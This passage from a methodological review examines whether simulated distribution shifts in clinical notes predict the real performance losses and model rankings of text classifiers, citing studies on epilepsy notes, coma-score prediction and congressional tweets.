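Suppose a hospital plans to replace its note template, and a tester rewrites 500 old notes to fit the new template. The rewrites may not look like the real new notes, they may lower the classifier's score more or less than the real notes would, or they may make the wrong model look best. A simulation can be accurate in one of these respects but not another, so each needs separate evidence.

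The tester can check the form of the change by running the two-sample test described earlier on the rewrites and some real new notes, which don't have to be labeled. To check the size of the loss, the tester needs labels for the real notes and can then compare the loss on them with the loss on the rewrites. Checking the ranking of models requires the same labels and scores for several models on both sets. Rewrites that exaggerate the new template make the loss look too large, but the best model may still score highest on them, which is enough for a hospital choosing between two products. A hospital deciding how many flagged notes nurses should recheck also needs an accurate estimate of the loss.

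Generated notes can differ from real ones in unintended ways. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026), which studies the removal of names and other identifying details, compares real veterinary notes with artificial ones. The artificial notes were shorter, with a median of 231 characters against 333, and never repeated an identifier within a note. Every artificial note with identifying details included a person's name, while about a quarter of the real ones had only other details, such as a date. Tests on the artificial notes would therefore not show how well a program handles notes whose only identifier is a date.

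The effect of real drift also depends on its direction in time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) trains language models on text from one year and tests them on text from another. Their error grew with the number of years in between, and it grew faster towards the future than towards the past. Ovcharov's Ukrainian models showed the same asymmetry. For a tester who has no future notes, training on recent notes and testing on old ones would probably underestimate the loss.

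### One method on injected and natural shifts

Landeiro and Culotta made the most direct comparison, testing backdoor adjustment both on shifts they injected by resampling and on data that had shifted naturally. They measured each shift as the correlation between label and confounder in the training data minus the same correlation in the test data.

| Texts | Label | Confounder | Kind of shift | Gap in correlation |
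|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | City | Sex | Injected | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | Horror film or not | Injected | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress | Party | Healthcare or another topic | Natural, gradual | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Speeches in the Canadian Parliament | Party | In government or opposition | Natural, sudden | 2 |

Under the most extreme shifts injected into the Twitter data, the adjusted model was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, but it was about 2 points less accurate when there was no shift. The curves for the film reviews were much flatter because few of the films were horror films, so the confounder had little effect.

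For the Congress test, the researchers trained the models on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested them on four-week periods between January 2014 and August 2016. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.785 when the correlation was the same in both periods and 0.64 when it differed by 0.4. The adjusted model scored about 8 points higher at that difference. Over all pairs of periods, its advantage was slight, which suggests that most differences were well below 0.4.

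The largest injected gap was therefore four times the largest gap in the Congress tweets. Tan and colleagues' main shifted test also has a much larger gap, 1.2. They split labels and sources evenly, so the correlation is $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)$, which rises from $-0.6$ to $0.6$ as $\log_{10}\alpha$ goes from $-0.6$ to $0.6$. A gap of 0.4, the largest in the Congress tweets, would end at $\alpha = 0.67$, where the source with more positives in training still has more. Overall accuracy in this design changes in proportion to the correlation, so a gap of 0.4 would lower accuracy by a third as much as their main test does.

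But the natural shift did more harm than its size suggests. On the Twitter data with injected shift, the adjusted model clearly beat logistic regression only at gaps of about 0.6 or more, whereas on the Congress data it was already well ahead at 0.4. Healthcare may be a stronger cue to a politician's party than sex is to a Twitter user's city. The subjects and vocabulary of the tweets must also have changed in two and a half years, which the correlation doesn't measure. Adjustment recovered roughly 8 of the 14.5 points that logistic regression lost, so the confounder probably caused at least half of the loss. The rest could also come from the confounder, if the adjustment was incomplete, or from other changes.

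Even the Congress test is partly artificial. To isolate the shift, the researchers subsampled the tweets so that both parties had equal shares in training and testing, and they kept politicians in a training set out of the matching test set. A deployed classifier would also have faced changes in the party shares.

Real shifts aren't always milder than injected ones. In the Canadian data, every Liberal in the 36th Parliament belonged to the governing party. By the 39th, the Conservatives governed, so the correlation between being a Liberal and being in the governing party went from 1 to −1, the largest change possible. A hospital could cause a similar reversal by swapping two wards' patients.

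The expected size of the shift matters for tuning as well as testing. Landeiro and Culotta choose the strength of their adjustment by injecting many shifts into the training data, with $b$ (the share of positives in one group) ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. They then favour settings with a high average F1 and little variation across the shifts. If the real gap will rarely exceed 0.4, a tester who uses the whole range may pick a stronger adjustment than necessary.

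As earlier sections described, Subbaswamy and colleagues' worst-case estimate closely matched the result at a real second hospital, but Roychowdhury and colleagues' invented rule change was far easier to learn than Amazon's real one.

### What real changes have cost clinical classifiers

Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, took encoders fine-tuned on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania and applied them to notes by other groups of clinicians. The encoders classify whether a patient has been seizure-free and find the passages that give seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. The new notes came from other neurologists and other clinicians at the same institution, and from epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan, with 100 notes from each group.

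| Task | New notes | Loss of agreement with human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure freedom | Other neurologists, same institution | 17 points |
| Seizure freedom | Other clinicians, same institution | 29 points |
| Seizure freedom | Epilepsy specialists, Michigan | 12 points |
| Seizure frequency | Epilepsy specialists, Michigan | 1 point |
| Date of last seizure | Epilepsy specialists, Michigan | 1 point |

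Classifier performance fell more with a change of specialty within one institution than with a move to another institution. For a tester who has only one hospital's archive, splitting it by specialty may therefore give a harder and more realistic test than any rewriting of the texts.

These notes differed in several ways at once. The readers could not tell whether the patient was seizure-free in 8% of the specialists' notes, 20% of the other neurologists' and 35% of the other clinicians'. Only 7% of the other clinicians' notes gave a seizure frequency, against 36% of the specialists'. The encoders were good at recognising that a note gave no frequency, so their F1 on this task rose by 12 points on the other clinicians' notes. F1 over the two passage-finding tasks fell by at least 11 points on notes that did contain an answer. A tester would have predicted only the rise by resampling the notes,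 and only the fall by rewriting them.

Xie and colleagues compared the sentence containing the answer with the training notes, and did the same separately for the text around it. The most consistent difference between specialties was in the meaning of the surrounding text, where a tester might not look. A simulation that only rephrases what the note says about seizures would miss this difference. Putting the same sentence among a cardiologist's findings would be closer to the real change.

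Some of the problems at Michigan arose in extracting the relevant passages for the encoders. Many notes lacked the usual section headings, so the researchers had to adapt the extraction program, and even then 15% of the passages lacked some of the necessary information. A simulated test that starts from correctly extracted passages can't reveal this problem. The Michigan scores may also be slightly too high, because one researcher judged the encoders' answers instead of labelling the notes beforehand.

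*Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (Fernandes, Turley and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to measure the performance a model loses when it moves between hospitals. Its models use a day's notes to predict whether a patient's loss of consciousness was mild, moderate or severe. A model trained at Mass General Brigham had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 on MIMIC-III, and a model trained on both institutions had 0.96 on a combined test set, which suggests a loss of 6 points. But the two test sets are hard to compare, because about 96% of the days in the combined set came from Mass General Brigham, where 89% of days were mild, compared with 41% in MIMIC-III. AUPRC suggests no loss, since the transferred model scored 0.80 on MIMIC-III while the joint model scored 0.76 on Mass General Brigham's patients.

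Comparing both models on MIMIC-III is fairer, though the test sets still weren't identical and the joint model had seen MIMIC-III notes in training. The joint model's AUPRC there was 0.87, 7 points above the transferred model's. The cause of the transferred model's lower score is unclear. The Mass General Brigham notes date from 2017 to 2024 and the MIMIC-III notes from 2001 to 2012, and the two sets include different types of notes.

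In other studies, the loss in performance at a new hospital ranges from large to almost none. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* took an encoder that assigns injury severity codes and tested it on 244 patients at another trauma centre, where accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.713. The researchers call this a slight decrease, though 18 points is more than most hospitals would accept. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* trained a classifier at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The one trained at Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Massachusetts General as in cross-validation, but the one trained at Massachusetts General did significantly worse at Beth Israel Deaconess.

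The passage of time often reduces performance less. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, used coded hospital records instead of text to predict outcomes such as death and readmission. They trained on patients from 2009 to 2012 and tested on patients up to 2021. On tasks where performance declined, ROC-AUC fell by an average of 7% for a simple model and 3% for one built on a transformer after five to nine years. Rozova and colleagues found almost no decline over four further years at Melbourne. Losses can be larger in law. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), the 27.9-point loss on wartime cases was more than twice the widest gap between foundation models on any one task.

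A tester can't estimate the usual size of a real shift simply by averaging published accuracy losses. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) assembled 15 tasks from real data but kept only those on which well-tuned models showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy. A benchmark needs such tasks to compare remedies, but this selection leaves out the real shifts that did no harm.

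A shift described as natural may also be partly simulated. Pal (2023) reports in *CLIFT* that clinical question-answering models lost between 44% and 73% of their F1 under what the paper calls natural distribution shift. The test notes came from real patients in MIMIC-III, but Pal selected them by keyword and produced the questions from templates. Pal also lowercased the notes, removed punctuation and spelled out some abbreviations. If the training notes kept their original form, these steps added a simulated shift to the real one.

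### Whether the same model comes out ahead

The epilepsy notes also provide evidence on ranking. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the fine-tuned encoder for seizure freedom with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which received instructions but no labelled notes. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

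| Notes written by | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted Llama 2 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 84% | about 75% | about 62% |
| Other neurologists | 67% | 76% | 47% |
| Other clinicians | 52% | 49% | 35% |

The encoder did better on specialists' notes, which it was trained on, while Llama 2 did better on other neurologists' notes. A hospital that tested the models only on specialists' notes would have chosen the weaker model for its general neurology clinic.

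The sample is small, however. If we treat the two scores as independent, Llama 2's 9-point lead on the 100 notes by neurologists has an approximate 95% interval of −3 to 21 points. The evidence is stronger that the gap between the models changed, since it moved by about 18 points between the two groups of notes, with an interval from 4 to 32. Ojemann and colleagues didn't simulate the change of specialty, so we don't know whether a simulation would have predicted the reversal. An easy way to find out would be to rewrite the specialists' notes in a general neurologist's style and score both models again.

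The encoder's lead over always predicting the most common label (last column of the table) shrank only from 22 points on the specialists' notes to 20 on the other neurologists' and 17 on the other clinicians'. Much of its decline may therefore come from the new mix of labels, which resampling could reproduce.

The adjusted model was at or near the top in most of Landeiro and Culotta's tests, but the order of the other methods varied more. Downsampling matched it at the extremes of the injected Twitter shifts but came about ten points behind on the film reviews, where it had to discard most of the data. In the Canadian test, where examples from the new parliament were gradually added to the training set, downsampling led by 5 to 15 points with five new examples but had lost its lead to the adjusted model by 58. A method that predicts label and confounder together was the worst on the injected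 Twitter data and ended level with the best in Canada. One simulated test is therefore a poor basis for ranking five methods, but because the datasets differ, the change in order doesn't show that injection itself is misleading.

The ranking of methods may hold better when the data change little. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a method that suppresses features inside an encoder that reflect documentation quirks rather than the patient's condition. The researchers developed it on MIMIC-IV to predict death within 30 days, then applied it to MIMIC-III. The gains carried over, and each encoder still did best with the same family of tools for finding such features. But the researchers decline to call this a test of distribution shift, because both collections come from the same hospital. The collections also overlap between 2008 and 2012, so some patients may be in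 both.

A convincing study of ranking would need more models than most of these studies have. By chance, two models will appear in the same order on simulated and real data half the time, but five will match completely only once in 120 times. Tan and colleagues' 18 training methods would be a good starting point if someone also scored them on notes from a third hospital. The scores would be useful mainly for checking whether upsampling and downsampling still beat the other methods, which were too close to each other for their order to mean much.

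### Describing a shift well enough to simulate it

A tester can only simulate a change that someone has identified. In *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) built a benchmark for methods that identify such changes. They start from real notes and induce a known difference between two sets, so they can check whether a method describes that difference correctly.

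A planted shift can involve a binary feature (say, whether a note mentions smoking) or a continuous one (say, the patient's age). SIReNs, the researchers' own method, explains the difference between two sets of notes by selecting representative notes from each for a person to compare. It recovered salient binary shifts well but struggled with subtler ones. On continuous shifts, it performed far worse than an oracle that had the true answer.

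Sample size accounts for some of this difficulty, whatever the method. Suppose a tester has 200 notes from before a change and 200 from after it. If the share that mention a certain drug rises from 20% to 60%, the difference is about nine standard errors, and a simple count would reveal it. A rise from 20% to 25% is only 1.2 standard errors. The tester would need about 1,100 notes from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more to correct for testing hundreds of other words that might also have changed.

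Simulations are therefore likely to reproduce the obvious part of a real change, such as a new heading or a new drug, and omit the gradual part. Xie and colleagues used similarity scores to show that the text around the key sentence had changed, but a tester can't tell from a score how to rewrite a note to reproduce that change.

Planting a shift is also a good way to check a search that finds no shift. Before concluding that this year's notes match last year's, the tester can take two random samples of last year's notes, plant the smallest change that would matter in one of them, and see whether the method describes it. If the method misses the change in most attempts, finding no difference in the new notes is only weak evidence that they match last year's.

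### The argument over realism

*Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri, 2018) emulated more than a dozen shifts in MIMIC-III, using measurements over time instead of text. When the training and test patients differed in age, sex or race, AUPRC ranged from 0.65 to 0.9. The researchers describe these as worst cases because they deliberately chose sets of diseases that differed between the groups. In the test that trained on men and tested on women, the positive label covered two heart conditions in training and three in testing. Both the patients and the label definition changed, so the loss can't be attributed to sex alone.

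Researchers who work on images have raised the same objection. Their synthetic benchmarks alter pictures by rules, for example by adding noise, and *GSCLIP* (2022) argues that such alterations "cannot represent natural shifts". Robustness to them may not carry over to photographs from a new setting. *GSCLIP* makes this point while reviewing benchmarks and does not base it on an experiment. Similarly, a text classifier that copes with random typos may still fail on a new doctor's abbreviations.

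The objection to simulation is stronger for clinical text. Real changes often occur together, as in both the coma notes and the epilepsy notes. The proportions of labels and sources also change, although many tests hold them fixed. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) addresses this by using two versions of its data, one with roughly equal numbers of each diagnosis and one with the proportions seen in clinics.

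The result can also depend on which attribute the tester shifts. Landeiro and Culotta classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative while varying how the label correlated with the type of business and with the reviewer's sex. Adjusting for the type of business raised F1 by up to 20%. Adjusting for sex slightly lowered it, because the reviews contained few signs of the writer's sex and that shift did little harm, so a tester who had shifted only sex would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

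Simulations also tend to assume that each text's source is recorded correctly. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabelled the sex of some Twitter users in the training data, the adjusted model lost much of its advantage in F1 (previously 0.82 against 0.78). The same loss could occur at a hospital that records the wrong ward for patients who move during their stay.

When a real shift changes several things at once, a tester can't tell which of them affected the score. Fernandes and colleagues' result could come from the patients, the period or the types of note. A controlled test could separate the possible causes, starting with the label mix. Mass General Brigham's test set has enough severe cases to resample about 200,000 patient-days with the same shares of mild, moderate and severe cases as MIMIC-III. If the model's AUPRC on that set were close to 0.87, the mix of cases would not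 explain the lower score on MIMIC-III, and the tester could examine the notes next.

A hospital can also use a controlled test to rule out a model. If a classifier loses 20 points when the positive rates of two wards change by no more than they did last year, the hospital has good reason to reject it. Another change might offset the loss, as the scarcity of seizure frequencies did for the epilepsy encoders, but the hospital shouldn't count on that.

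A simulation can also change several things at once. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 85% on the original notes, 82% after resampling the labels, 79% after rewriting the style and 72% after both. The separate losses add up to 9 points, but the joint loss is 13. Testing each change separately would miss the extra 4 points, which arise only when the changes are combined. Testing every combination of two changes takes four test sets, including the original notes, but five changes would take 32, so the tester has to choose the combinations that the hospital expects.

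Testers could settle the dispute over realism more easily if they checked their simulations against changes that have already happened. MIMIC-IV makes this possible for clinical notes because it assigns each note to a three-year period between 2008 and 2022. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) uses these periods to divide discharge summaries, labelled with diagnosis codes, into five sets. A tester could read only the notes from 2017 to 2019, predict how the next three years of notes will differ, simulate that shift, and compare its form, the loss and the ranking of models with those found using the real notes. Earlier periods are less suitable because the researchers had to convert their ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, which may introduce label changes that did not come from doctors. The later period also includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which a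 tester working from the 2017 to 2019 notes would not have thought to simulate.
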